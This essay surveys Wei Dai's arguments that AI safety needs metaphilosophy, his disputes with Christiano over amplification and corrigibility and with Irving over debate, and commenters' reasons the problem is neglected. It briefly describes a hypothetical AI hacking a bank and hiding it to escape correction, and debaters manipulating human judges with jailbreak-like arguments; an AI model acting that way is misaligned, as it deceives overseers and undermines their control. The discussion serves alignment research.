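# Wei Dai's "Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy" and why so few people took up the problem

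## What metaphilosophy is and why Dai thought AI safety needed it

Metaphilosophy is the study of what people are doing when they reason about philosophical questions, such as free will or the moral standing of insects, and what makes such reasoning succeed. Mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a proof, and a reader can check one line by line. Scientists agree, a little less firmly, on what makes an experiment a fair test of a hypothesis. Philosophers have no comparable standard, so two of them can read the same arguments for decades and still disagree, with no procedure they both accept for finding out which of them went wrong.

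Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. According to the biography in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), he has also long worked on AI safety, metaphilosophy and decision theory, the theory of how an agent should choose. He has written for many years on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, where he asked on 1 September 2023 why almost nobody else was working on metaphilosophy.

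By then he had been arguing for the subject's importance for more than a decade. His February 2019 essay, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, is his fullest statement of what it involves. When a commenter asked how anyone could know they had "solved" metaphilosophy, Dai answered that he imagined having about as good an understanding of what we are doing, or should be doing, when we do philosophy as we now have of mathematics and science. The "should" matters because an exact description of how philosophers argue would include their fashions and vanities, and an AI that copied the description would copy those too. Dai wants an account of how the reasoning ought to go, ideally one good enough to write down as an algorithm. The fallback is for an AI to consult or imitate human philosophers as a black box, without anyone understanding how their reasoning works.

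### The danger of acting on a wrong answer

Dai opens the 2019 essay by claiming that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, would probably cause "astronomical (or beyond astronomical) waste" if wrong philosophical ideas guided it. Astronomical waste is the loss of most of the value that a good civilisation could create with the resources it could reach.

Suppose, for example, that an AI manages the settlement of other star systems for people who sincerely want it to prevent suffering, and it has to decide whether software minds can suffer. If it wrongly concludes that they cannot, it may run trillions of miserable ones as labour. If it wrongly concludes that every simple learning program can, it may leave most of the available resources idle. The AI disobeys no one in either case. Errors in decision theory could do as much damage, since an agent's decision theory determines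 how it responds to threats and when it makes irrevocable commitments. Intent alignment, which means making an AI try to do what its user or developer wants, does not remove this danger, because the user may not know the answer either.

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai listed the ways he knew of that things could still go right. People could solve all the important philosophical problems first and program in the answers. They could solve metaphilosophy and program that in, so that the AI could work out the answers itself. The AI could learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or run simulations of humans to do the work. Humanity could halt technological progress after building AI but before colonising space, and reflect for thousands or millions of years. Or AIs could stay under their users' control and keep them safe until enough of them got the philosophy right.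 Dai concluded that each route is hard to complete without something going wrong, because developers compete, coordination is difficult, and people's values can easily shift or be manipulated.

A list of this kind proves little by itself, and the first commenter, Shmi, called it an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that when people work on a problem for some time and every approach they find looks hard, that is evidence that the problem is hard. Another commenter, William_S, raised a better challenge when he asked how much philosophy a merely "pretty good" future requires, as opposed to the best possible one. Dai conceded a significant chance that we "just get lucky" and the necessary part turns out to be easy. His case depends on not wanting to gamble on that when the stakes are so high.

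### Why philosophy is slow, and why nobody can tell when it is done

Dai's 2019 essay describes philosophy in several overlapping ways. He first describes it as what we do with confusing questions, those for which we have no established method. He then asks why some questions lack a method, and answers with an idea from machine learning. A learning system does well on cases like those in its training data but often fails under distributional shift, when the cases differ from that data. Humans face distributional shift too. Our moral habits formed around neighbours and relatives, and they do not clearly settle whether reinforcement learning algorithms deserve moral concern, or whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eye of each of an enormous number of people. But people can sometimes notice that a case is strange, feel confused instead of answering by reflex,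 and start to reason, whereas machine learning systems, Dai wrote, extrapolate to such cases "in an essentially random way".

Philosophy may be a fully general method for solving problems, and Dai sees no reason to think otherwise, but it is slow. A person can spend a lifetime on one philosophical problem without becoming very confident in an answer, and humanity has worked on some of them for thousands of years. It therefore makes sense to use philosophy to develop faster methods. People used it to work out the scientific method rather than to answer each scientific question, and to develop logic rather than to settle theorems one at a time. Working on metaphilosophy would apply the same approach to philosophy itself.

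Dai also compares how people argue in philosophy and in mathematics. A proof settles a mathematical dispute, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing flaws. In philosophy, every argument prompts a counterargument, and there may be no fixed number of rounds after which the dispute is settled.

Dai's most exact comparison is with the General Turing Machine described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, writes its answer and stops. A General Turing Machine can edit what it has written and need never stop. It counts as having solved a problem if it makes only finitely many edits and its final answer is correct.

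The halting problem is to determine, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that no ordinary machine can do this for every program. A General Turing Machine can do it with at most one change to its answer, though the answer may be wrong until that change. The machine first prints "does not halt", then runs the program step by step and changes its answer to "halts" if the program stops. If the program stops at step one million, the answer is wrong until then and right afterwards. If the program never stops, the first answer was already right.

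Someone reading the machine's output can be sure the answer is final only if it is "halts". Even after a billion steps, "does not halt" may describe a program that runs forever or one that will stop at the next step. The reader also has no way to calculate how long to wait. If a formula gave, for each program, a number of steps after which the answer was sure to be settled, an ordinary computer could solve the halting problem by running the machine for that long, which is impossible. The problem is worse in philosophy, where we can revise our answers any number of times and in either direction, so we may already have the right view of some moral question and be unable to tell.

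The comparison assumes that human philosophy, if left to continue, would converge on correct answers, which nobody has shown. Dai treats this more as a hope than a premise. In 2025 he wrote that he thinks or hopes humans make philosophical progress collectively, in some mysterious way that he wishes he understood.

### What machine learning could copy

Dai reasons that if we depended on a machine like Schmidhuber's and could not take it apart, we would want either to protect it or to copy it. Protecting it means stopping technological progress while people think, or having an AI take its goals from simulated humans in a safe virtual environment. Copying it means training a model on the visible behaviour of people doing philosophy. Dai objects that the original has internal states nobody can observe, and that without understanding the original, nobody can verify that the copy would settle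 on the same answers.

Dai illustrates the first problem by dividing philosophical reasoning into three activities. People propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, they evaluate existing ones, and they update some hidden state based on everything they have considered, which changes how they propose and evaluate from then on. Evaluation looks learnable, since one can collect many human verdicts on arguments and train a model to predict them. A search algorithm could then look for the arguments the model scores highest. Dai allows that this might work, but he sees no way to be confident that leaving out the other two activities would not end in disaster, especially in the long run. He also expected both to be hard for machine learning, because examples of really new philosophical ideas are scarce and the hidden state never appears in the data.

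Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher summarising Dai's argument for a newsletter in 2019, questioned whether training data for philosophy was scarce. He argued that philosophers write a great deal, much of it on the internet, so philosophy might even be easier to automate than experimental science. Dai replied that scientists write far more, and that experiments can correct a model when it goes astray. Philosophy has no such ground truth, he said, so developers cannot push a model as hard without it going "off the rails". Shah accepted this for direct training on philosophical work. The scarcity argument has weakened more than the rest of Dai's case, since models now train on far more text than in 2019. But more text does not obviously reveal the hidden state, because a published argument shows its author's conclusion and little of how years of reading changed the author's judgement.

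The commenter who had asked about "solving" metaphilosophy proposed to address the verification problem by building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, testing them against human reasoning held back from training, and gaining confidence as the models come to agree. Dai thought this much riskier than real understanding, because every model might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody yet knows to test for. He preferred to put the best philosophers and AI researchers in a safe and productive setting, free of time pressure, and let them decide what to delegate.

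### Iterated distillation and amplification

Much of Dai's criticism in these years was aimed at a plan by Paul Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021). The plan, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), begins with a human who answers questions and a weak AI that has learned to imitate the human. In the amplification step, the human takes on a harder question by splitting it into smaller ones, giving those to many copies of the AI, and combining the results. This is slow, but the team can do more than the human alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new AI to give the team's answers directly and quickly. The new AI then replaces the old one as the human's assistant, and the cycle repeats. The hope is that ability grows with each round while the intention to help, which came from the human, survives.

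In an early comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked promising only because few people had criticised it in public. He also doubted that AIs that depend on human oversight could compete with AIs that do not, and said he would rather aim for a design that could correct its own philosophical errors. In March 2018 Christiano sought criticism himself, offering $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence that his approach was doomed.

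Dai's main objection, in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), is that splitting a task can prevent people from using what they know. A skilled translator's knowledge is stored in neural connections that introspection cannot reach, and the translator can use it only when seeing a sentence in context. If one person sees the word "light" and another sees the rest of the sentence, neither can use a translator's knowledge to tell whether the word means "not heavy" or "not dark". IDA still splits tasks because a task may be too large for one person to take in, and because a short, simple input is less likely to contain something that manipulates the person reading it.

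Dai argued that the same loss would affect corrigibility, roughly the disposition to help users and keep them in control. A corrigible person builds up a picture of the user, uses it to interpret ambiguous requests, and weighs several considerations at once, mostly by judgement they could not spell out. Splitting this work into fragments produces an over-literal assistant that misreads requests without noticing. Christiano had already accepted that some ability would be lost, and wrote of an "impoverished overseer" able to answer only the billion most common queries. He proposed letting the system learn what it lacked from outside sources, including human experts. Dai replied that if the system learns from people in large pieces, it risks corrupting them and then learning from the corrupted versions, but if it learns in small pieces, it misses the knowledge it needs.

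The post is about translation and helpfulness, and Dai does not mention philosophy in it. His three-part model of the following year suggests why the objection should apply more strongly to philosophy. If long reflection works partly by changing the person who reflects, then many people who each work briefly and pass on written results may never see what is wrong with an argument, as one person might after years of thought. A defender of IDA could reply that civilisation already works like this, since each philosopher dies and leaves only books, although those philosophers each had decades to think. It is an empirical question how short the pieces of work can become before something essential is lost. Dai doubted that small experiments could settle the dispute over amplification, because he expected clear results only after a great deal of amplification.

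Christiano considered the objection reasonable but not decisive, and replied in the thread by distinguishing two kinds of failure. Dai had imagined an AI that is told to make money and hacks into a bank because it does not know that its user would object. Christiano regarded this as incompetence. He would call the AI incorrigible only if it hid the hack to escape correction, or weakened the means by which humans find out and object. He hoped to rule out incorrigible behaviour reliably, so that the AI would need only enough competence to land in what he called a "basin of attraction", from which an AI that accepts correction moves towards good outcomes as its mistakes are discovered. The strength of this answer depends on whether corrigibility is a definite enough property to train for. Dai added a note to his post acknowledging that he had misread Christiano's use of the word. In the comments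 on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano agreed that if there is a useful concept here, it "has definitely not been pinned down yet".

Christiano replied that metaphilosophy is a separate problem from AI control, his term then for getting AI systems to do what people want, and that worries about metaphilosophy should not much reduce enthusiasm for his work on AI control. He was less confident in his two supporting estimates, that philosophical errors would do only modest harm over the next "subjective century" and that Dai overestimated how much AI would speed up technology relative to philosophy.

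The separation works if users can correct their philosophical mistakes later, since an AI that tries to help them will also help them think. Dai doubted that correction can wait. Users in a fast-changing world must answer questions they have never faced, and an AI with no bad intent may damage their judgement merely by asking them such questions. Shah thought a cautious AI could hold back risky questions until it and its users had worked out which ones do harm. Dai thought that working this out would itself probably require hard philosophy.

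### The same objection to debate

In May 2025, Dai raised this point again, as an objection to debate, a training proposal in which AIs argue opposite sides and a human judges. He said that debate had largely inspired the 2019 essay. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. One of its assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that judges will face.

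Dai's comment challenged that assumption, arguing that training itself could put the judges in unfamiliar situations. A judge who faces a new kind of question may give a confused answer or need a very long time to think, and a debater may stumble on an argument that works on the human the way a jailbreak works on a chatbot. One commenter made much the same distinction as Christiano, calling the choice of a good process of moral deliberation a serious problem but "totally orthogonal" to making debate work.

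Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, broadly agreed with the concern. His team was looking for protocols that report uncertainty when new questions differ too much from familiar ones, and he suggested stating parts of a subject formally so that less depends on human judgement. He acknowledged that the method will not be competitive if the important questions lie too far outside what judges can handle. Dai did not think formalisation could help in time. He argued that proposed formal solutions in decision theory had looked good at first but turned out to have flaws, and that philosophers would take too long to certify a new one. He added that once people accept a bad philosophical idea, it is hard to talk them out of it.

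Irving compared our current philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, which is false but works across a wide range, and whose limits physicists could see before they had a better theory. He suggested that an AI might likewise decline questions beyond the range of our theories and stay useful on the rest. Dai objected that we can see our theories fail on particular questions but cannot say formally where they hold, and that decision theory is in a more confusing state than the analogy suggests. Irving also acknowledged that declining the hard questions is safe only if nobody needs the better theory to survive, and that somebody might need it in a contest between several AIs.

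## Why so few people worked on it, according to Dai and the commenters

Christiano, Shah and Irving all answered Dai's objections in detail, but none of them took up metaphilosophy themselves. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why almost nobody had. The post drew more replies than he expected, several from people who shared his interest and explained why they were doing something else.

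### The ladder and the questions

The post begins with Dai's account of how his interests developed. He became interested in science at about 10, and in the philosophy of science at 15, because the scientific method seemed worth studying. By 20 he thought that probability theory, as a theory of how to revise degrees of belief, elegantly explained how science works. But it left puzzles about observers who can forget things, or who may have copies and can't tell which copy they are. At 25 he moved to decision theory, partly to find out where probability theory comes from and partly because AI might need it. He and others made some progress on both subjects without finishing either. At 35 he asked where decision theory comes from, and concluded that it comes from philosophers trying to do philosophy. At 45 he was making little progress working alone on metaphilosophy, and began to ask why others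 weren't working on it too.

Each move seemed to Dai the obvious next step, but he estimated that each left behind 90 to 99 percent of the people who had come that far. His estimate is an impression rather than a count. There are four steps from science to metaphilosophy, so if 90 percent of people stop at each one, one person in 10,000 reaches metaphilosophy, and if 99 percent stop, one in 100 million does. The lower dropout rate would leave enough people for a small profession, and the higher one almost nobody. In either case, very few people would reach metaphilosophy even if no single step were unusual.

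Dai's first question was why virtually nobody else cared about metaphilosophy or about the philosophical competence of AIs and of future civilisation, even as other areas of AI safety attracted money and talent. He accepted that people might think the problem too hard to work on, but he didn't think that explained why they weren't warning others about it. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and nobody had mentioned the problem.

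Dai also asked how to recruit attention and resources. He could use his fame in cryptography, or fund a prize or grant programme himself, as Christiano had done on a small scale to attract criticism of IDA. He was inclined to do neither, though he said he was open to persuasion. His reasons were inertia, unfamiliarity with such things and doubt that the money would achieve anything. He also feared attracting people "who don't have the highest caliber of thinking", and worried about what a prize would signal, since good ideas are supposed to win attention on their merits without their author paying for it.

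Dai's last question was what the neglect implies, most obviously for how the transition to advanced AI will go, but also for other civilisations in the universe or multiverse. If ours is typical, and reaches powerful AI with hardly anyone working on metaphilosophy, then philosophical competence may be rare elsewhere too, which would affect the values and decision theories those civilisations end up with.

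### Four people who knew about the problem

Dai had a better idea of why people in AI safety, as opposed to the merely curious, had not taken up metaphilosophy. He described four people he knew without naming them, because most of the information came from private conversations.

Person A is fairly confident that the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human abilities, will gain a big lead over its rivals. If it is aligned, A expects it to quickly work out how to upload people, which means running their minds on computers, and then to defer to the uploads on philosophical questions. Person B thinks philosophical competence won't be very hard to achieve and has a specific idea for how to do it, but has been too busy to publish or discuss it. Person C works mostly on other parts of AI safety and keeps metaphilosophy in the back of their mind. Person D considers the problem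 important and too neglected, but has a comparative advantage in solving intent alignment.

Dai had no full explanation and offered these as partial clues. He concluded from them that the situation is a long way from "humanity has got this handled". C and D do not dispute the problem's importance. D may have a sound reason to work on something D is better at, but if everyone who understands a problem does the same, nobody works on it. A commenter asked Dai to get B's idea, even as a one-paragraph summary or rough notes.

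### No field to join

Commenting on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Domenic put much of the responsibility on Dai. He argued that anyone who wants to start a new field has to build it, and that the best way is to show that its problems are tractable as well as interesting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had attracted people to "rationality" with long series of essays and with fan fiction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, had slowly but visibly produced results that others could extend. The big AI companies offered good salaries and publications. Domenic saw nothing comparable from Dai, and thought that Dai would have gathered at least a small following if he had published regular updates on metaphilosophy from age 35 to 45. Another commenter recommended hiring an organiser and running regular retreats,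 which had worked well for their own research.

Will Aldred gave a similar explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2024. He found Dai's writing persuasive and thought more people should work on the subject, but he struggled to imagine anyone switching to it. He knew of no research agenda that divided the problem into manageable parts. Training programmes for new AI safety researchers had no stream where people could try it under a mentor. Money and status drew promising people towards experimental work on intent alignment, so anyone who chose metaphilosophy would need savings and some disregard for what others thought.

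Dai answered with several possible starting points. Researchers could fine-tune a language model for better philosophical reasoning and see how far that goes. They could train another model purely to persuade, and try to use the difference between the two to remove persuasion that does not depend on valid argument. They could look for measures of progress that would be hard to game. But he suspected the bottleneck might just as well be a lack of social proof that the problem was worth anyone's time. His posts on it usually got upvotes but few supporting comments, so he could not tell who agreed with him.

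Dai had written a good deal about metaphilosophy by 2023, as the 2019 essays show, but those essays lack a first task that a newcomer could complete. Domenic's advice to produce a stream of results was hard for Dai to act on, because he had just said that he was not getting many. The successful fields also had organisations and paid jobs, so their success is weak evidence that regular posts by one person would have been enough.

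### What happens to people who become philosophers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former philosophy graduate student who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, doubted that so few people climb the ladder. In his comment on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he guessed that a few hundred people a year take much the same path and end up in graduate school, as he did. There they decide they will never answer all the foundational questions and settle for good publications and a contribution to some subfield. He estimated that roughly ten thousand people start graduate school in philosophy each year, but thought only a minority had "epistemic ambition".

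Dai asked whether trained philosophers might be too attached to their own ideas. Dissatisfaction with his own solutions had helped push him towards more basic questions, but the decision theorists he had read did not seem to be trying very hard to find holes in theirs. Kokotajlo agreed and partly blamed incentives. On the job market, he had noticed pressure to be dogmatic in order to seem impressive. He also recalled a professor's cynical theory that authors should not mention an interesting flaw in their own argument, because a reviewer who finds it will see the chance to write an easy paper about it and so recommend publication.

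Academic philosophers who later replied to Dai on LessWrong gave a somewhat kinder account. Simon Goldstein told him that metaphilosophy is a flourishing subfield and that a growing group of philosophers works on AI safety. But when Dai asked for particular cases, Goldstein knew of no one who had turned to metaphilosophy because their original problems had proved too hard. He did think that frustration with ethics often leads people to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. The only example he could give of a philosopher showing interest in making future AIs philosophically competent was the end of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A second philosopher said that many colleagues become more interested in method as they gain experience, and thought that people also often give up on their theories. Outsiders seldom notice, in this philosopher's view, because nobody wants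 to publish a paper that only retracts a claim.

Dai explained that he meant a unified account of all philosophical reasoning, which is broader than metaethics and includes the reasoning used there. The academic subfield therefore does not refute his complaint, although it shows that "virtually nobody else interested in metaphilosophy" is too strong a description of universities.

In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told Dai that 99 percent of academic philosophers had not heard of the philosophical problems in AI safety and would be unlikely to change fields if they had. He thought perhaps 50 philosophers engaged with AI safety or with effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. He also thought that people working on AI did not much want this kind of research, and would probably not let it inform deployment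 unless its author also worked hard to meet and persuade the right people. Ord divided his own research time about evenly between philosophical work and essays on the growth of AI systems. The essays were in more demand, though he suspected that the philosophy generally mattered more.

Another philosopher in the same discussion had moved to AI safety full time, seriously considered the questions on Dai's list, and chosen other work. Each question would require a lot of reading and probably a book, few people would read it, and other philosophers would not accept its conclusions. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics, and very few of his colleagues came to agree with him. This reason is separate from career incentives, because better incentives would bring more people to the problem without making it easier to settle.

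### A small pool, or nothing to explain

Mitchell Porter thought that the question occurs only to people who already share some unusual assumptions. They have to believe that superhuman AI is coming, that its design will decide whether it turns out very well or very badly, and that the first such systems will set the rules for the rest of civilisation. He suspected that LessWrong was once the only intellectual community where that combination was common, and its members had many other problems to think about.

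Porter added that even those people might not call the missing ingredient philosophy, since many of them look down on what philosophers do. They might talk about metacognition or theory formation instead. He proposed looking for someone who had reached the same concern under another name, and considered Schmidhuber, who had also looked for the foundations of thought but found them in data compression. Another participant in the thread on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* offered slight support for this view, saying that their own work on how people change their basic concepts felt like metaphilosophy, though they were wary of the label. Differences in vocabulary may therefore explain some of the neglect, but they would not explain why Persons C and D, who recognised the problem under Dai's name for it, still worked on other things.

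Other commenters gave more ordinary reasons why so few people work on metaphilosophy. One said that many people in AI have little interest even in basic game theory, that those who enjoy decision theory could argue about its thought experiments forever, and that very few go on to wonder how the inventors of a decision theory came up with it. Another thought that hardly anyone has the temperament for metaphilosophy, and that most who do eventually find a topic that is more tractable or suits them better. Connor Leahy, who mainly questioned whether the problem is well defined and urgent, also mentioned that raising it makes a person look strange.

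One commenter said that ideas proposed by one person without an institution usually get little uptake, so it is unclear how much needs explaining. This probably explains why Dai's framing did not spread. It is less helpful in explaining why so few people arrived at the concern independently, which also puzzled Dai because he thought "all roads lead to metaphilosophy". And if the problem is real, the lack of attention is still worrying, even if it is common for such ideas.

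### Legible and illegible problems

Dai returned to neglected problems in November 2025 with an argument partly inspired by his discussion with the philosophers. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow deployment while it appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy an AI without noticing that the problem is unsolved. Dai added that problems illegible to leaders are also likely to be illegible to researchers and funders, who therefore neglect them.

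The post is mainly about what to work on. If leaders are waiting for a solution to one well-understood problem, and an obscure but equally deadly one needs ten more years of work, then solving the first problem three years sooner brings the AI three years sooner and leaves three fewer years to work on the second. Dai concluded that, for someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. Making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait. Dai had said for years that he wanted more philosophers in the field, and he had this idea while trying to understand why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment.

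Several commenters doubted the premise that leaders wait for obvious problems to be solved before deploying AI. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders press on despite obvious problems, this commenter warned, Dai's advice could draw scarce talent away from urgent work to "fruitless navel-gazing". When someone else raised a similar doubt, Dai replied that the conclusion would still follow if "legible" problems were replaced with those actually likely to delay deployment.

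This leaves the warning intact but weakens the recommendation. Dai's own examples of problems that delay deployment are fairly crude, such as a model that expresses a wish for human extinction or helps with bioweapons. If only problems of that kind make leaders wait, much legible safety work does no harm by Dai's reasoning, because it does not speed up deployment. Explaining a subtle philosophical problem to a chief executive may not slow deployment either. It could still attract researchers, but that is a smaller benefit than coming close to a solution.

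Another critic applied the point to Carlsmith, whose new job involved the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave. The critic argued that Anthropic would not delay a model because that document was mediocre, so without Carlsmith dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with worse instructions. The same critic said that problems often become tractable just when they become legible, because researchers can then demonstrate them in experiments. Dai mentioned a counterargument, which he attributed to Christiano, that people may need to solve legible problems first to gain the knowledge and skill for obscure ones. He responded by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to aim for.

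John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, largely shared Dai's suspicion of legible work but worried less about false confidence and more that the usual solutions make hidden problems worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

One commenter came closest to identifying what divides Dai from mainstream safety researchers. The commenter suggested that both camps already try to work on problems others will miss, but disagree about which problems decision-makers will come to see without help. The commenter traced the basic logic to a 2023 talk by AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Many researchers expect alignment failures to become obvious to everyone as AI grows more capable. Dai doubts that the same will happen with philosophical problems, where a wrong answer may not cause any visible malfunction.

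Readers kept asking for examples, and Dai responded with a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), which includes his objections to IDA. There he described AI philosophical competence as "largely still illegible and hence neglected". He felt somewhat hopeless about making every problem on the list clear to the people who matter, and suggested that it might be more effective to convince them that there are probably important problems they cannot see.

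Illegibility explains why leaders and funders neglected the problem better than it explains why Dai's acquaintances did. All four acquaintances understood the problem well enough to have a reason for leaving it to somebody or something else, and the philosopher who turned down Dai's questions understood them very well.

### Attention since 2023

A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* suggested that Carlsmith could make obscure problems legible to his colleagues at Anthropic, and Dai hoped he would. In January 2026, speaking for himself and not the company, Carlsmith published *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, which asks for more attention to the topic. He starts from an idea close to Dai's distributional shift. People use philosophy to decide how concepts such as honesty or manipulation apply to unfamiliar cases, and AIs will have to do the same in situations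 that humans may not understand. Carlsmith presents the issue to alignment researchers as a question of how AIs generalise beyond their training, which lends some support to Porter's guess about vocabulary.

Carlsmith agrees with Dai that a good future probably depends on getting questions about consciousness, ethics and decision theory right. But he denies that people must solve these questions now, or "meta-solve" them by becoming confident about how to do so. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well, but don't need to know the entire path.

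Institutional interest has also grown. Ten days after Aldred's comment in 2024, the philosopher Will MacAskill announced that he was looking into neglected AI topics other than alignment, perhaps with the aim of founding a research institution. In a June 2026 episode of its podcast, the research organisation Forethought interviewed Dai about whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post by Bentham's Bulldog, a visiting scholar at Forethought, considers how AIs could learn to answer questions whose answers are hard to verify. Forethought also devoted part of another episode to whether people could recognise an AI that was better at philosophy than they are.

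The essays and interviews are a real change from 2023, when Dai could not find a podcast on AI risk that raised the subject. But they still come from a small circle of people, several of whom already knew Dai's work, and they are not yet the agenda of well-defined problems that Aldred had looked for.

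## The objection that the problem is ill-defined or can wait

Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, made the fullest case against working on metaphilosophy now. He doubted that the subject was coherent, and thought that other problems had to come first even if it was. He had climbed much the same ladder as Dai and then "jumped back down", because most of the higher levels seemed to him abstract and confusing nonsense. But he also wrote, in his comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, that he was glad people like Dai existed and wished he could justify joining the work full time.

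### Whether there is a subject

Leahy complained that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem reaches metaphilosophy, more or less by definition. Dai had found it striking that every line of inquiry seemed to lead there, but Leahy took this as a warning, because he thought people who use a category large enough to contain everything are usually confused. Another commenter compared the idea to the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. Defenders of that hypothesis can stretch it to fit any observation, but it then gives no one a reason to expect or do anything different.

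Dai uses the term more narrowly. He wants to know how people should reason about questions that have no agreed method, and some questions about this are fairly definite. One commenter gave the example of whether philosophy's lack of grounding is inevitable or something people could fix. Leahy had an answer to that question, so he held a metaphilosophical view himself.

He thought humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. In his view, philosophy without that feedback goes wrong, and it can occupy clever young people forever, or "until they run out of funding". He thought people would learn more about metaphilosophy from building effective institutions, or from getting good at several sciences, than from academic philosophy. He expected building a company to clear up more of his own philosophical confusion than thinking hard in isolation.

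Dai found this hard to make sense of. He asked which philosophical questions a company would clarify, and who had ever succeeded this way. Leahy thought it more natural to ask what people can make progress on *without* constant feedback. He said that raising money, debating people live and failing a lot had taught him more about making decisions, and about his own values, than reading could have in the same time. He argued that physicists build particle accelerators to test their ideas about matter, so people who want to understand the human condition should do comparably hard things in the world. As a test of success, he suggested that someone who had solved metaphilosophy should be able to develop new sciences very fast, persuade billionaires and build organisations that last for generations.

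Leahy did not name a philosophical question that a company had settled, or an earlier thinker who had worked this way. Experience can correct people's ideas about what they value, and that matters for ethics. But an accelerator measures the thing the physicist is asking about, while a company's success is mostly evidence that its founder can hire, sell and persuade, which someone with a false theory of consciousness can also do. Leahy's test for success has a similar weakness, because billionaires are sometimes persuaded by bad arguments.

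Another commenter made a more modest claim that is easier to defend. People learn rules of thumb from real-world feedback, then try those rules on questions about the mind. Some rules carry over and others don't, so the further philosophers go beyond what people have tested, the larger their errors. Dai doubted that this described his own work. The only such rule he could think of was something like "computer science is cool, let's apply it to philosophy", which seemed too coarse to explain detailed reasoning. The commenter replied with the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. The idea comes from real betting, and philosophers use it to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. This is a good example of feedback entering philosophy indirectly, though it doesn't show which practical rule to borrow next.

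### If philosophy has no right answers

Leahy also suspected that there might be no correct way of doing philosophy to find, just as there are no correct preferences, and that people improvise from their background and surroundings. He still thought the opposite view worth taking seriously, because the study of computation did uncover something deep when very different definitions of a computing machine proved to be equivalent. Dai accepted that Leahy might be right. He had considered the possibility himself and wished more people would study it.

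Another commenter argued that the work would be more urgent if there were no correct way to do philosophy. If a correct way exists, a sufficiently capable AI might discover it, and people could leave the job to the AI. Otherwise, people have to decide which approaches they endorse before they delegate to agents smarter than themselves. The commenter did not think that mainstream research on intent alignment dealt with this. One could define intent alignment broadly enough to include it, but the commenter suspected that people might then use the broad definition to justify research that addressed only the narrow one.

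Someone else in the thread described how the default could go wrong. Many AI safety researchers think a powerful mind could have almost any final goal, and that developers who do not deliberately give it the goals they want will therefore probably get others. The same may be true of its decision theory and the beliefs it holds before seeing any evidence. Two equally intelligent AIs could then study the same arguments and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Developers who wanted an AI to do philosophy in the way they would endorse on reflection would need a way to make it do so.

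Leahy called the reversed argument "not an unreasonable position". He thought the best response was to improve global coordination and collective reasoning, but that there was too little time for this, so the practical choice was to gain more time. In an example that sounds like one of Dai's, he suggested that AI systems short of full general intelligence might intensify propaganda until nearly everyone was "functionally insane", and that an aligned AI that arrived afterwards would be neither able nor willing to undo the damage.

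The reversal shows that scepticism about right answers doesn't make the problem go away. The reversal is weaker as an argument for research, because if no approach is correct, people might have to settle the matter by voting or bargaining. A theory would then help only by making the options clear.

Leahy thought some approaches were better than others. He compared philosophy to the algorithms that train neural networks, none of which is best for every problem, though some are better at the problems people care about. A critic replied that nobody can specify what people care about without presupposing some metaphilosophy. Leahy treated this as an abstract quarrel over words. That may be true in conversation, but an AI that acts for people with conflicting values needs a method for working out what they care about, and different methods will give different results.

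### Extinction and the length of a pause

Leahy's practical objection was that metaphilosophy belonged among the problems that are "important, but not (as) urgent". He expected AI to kill everyone unless people made very rapid progress on regulation and safety. He also did not think the world's problem was a lack of philosophical sophistication. In his view, even communities that cared about philosophy failed at basic morality, because their members worked for organisations that were increasing the risk of extinction.

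Dai replied that everyone dying isn't the worst possible outcome. He was a bit more scared, from a selfish perspective, of surviving into a dystopia powered by a superintelligent AI that was aligned only in some narrow technical sense. He was less sure from an impartial perspective, but thought it at least plausible that building an aligned AI would be bad if nobody had made sure the resulting civilisation was safe. He considered the lack of better arguments about such questions a bottleneck.

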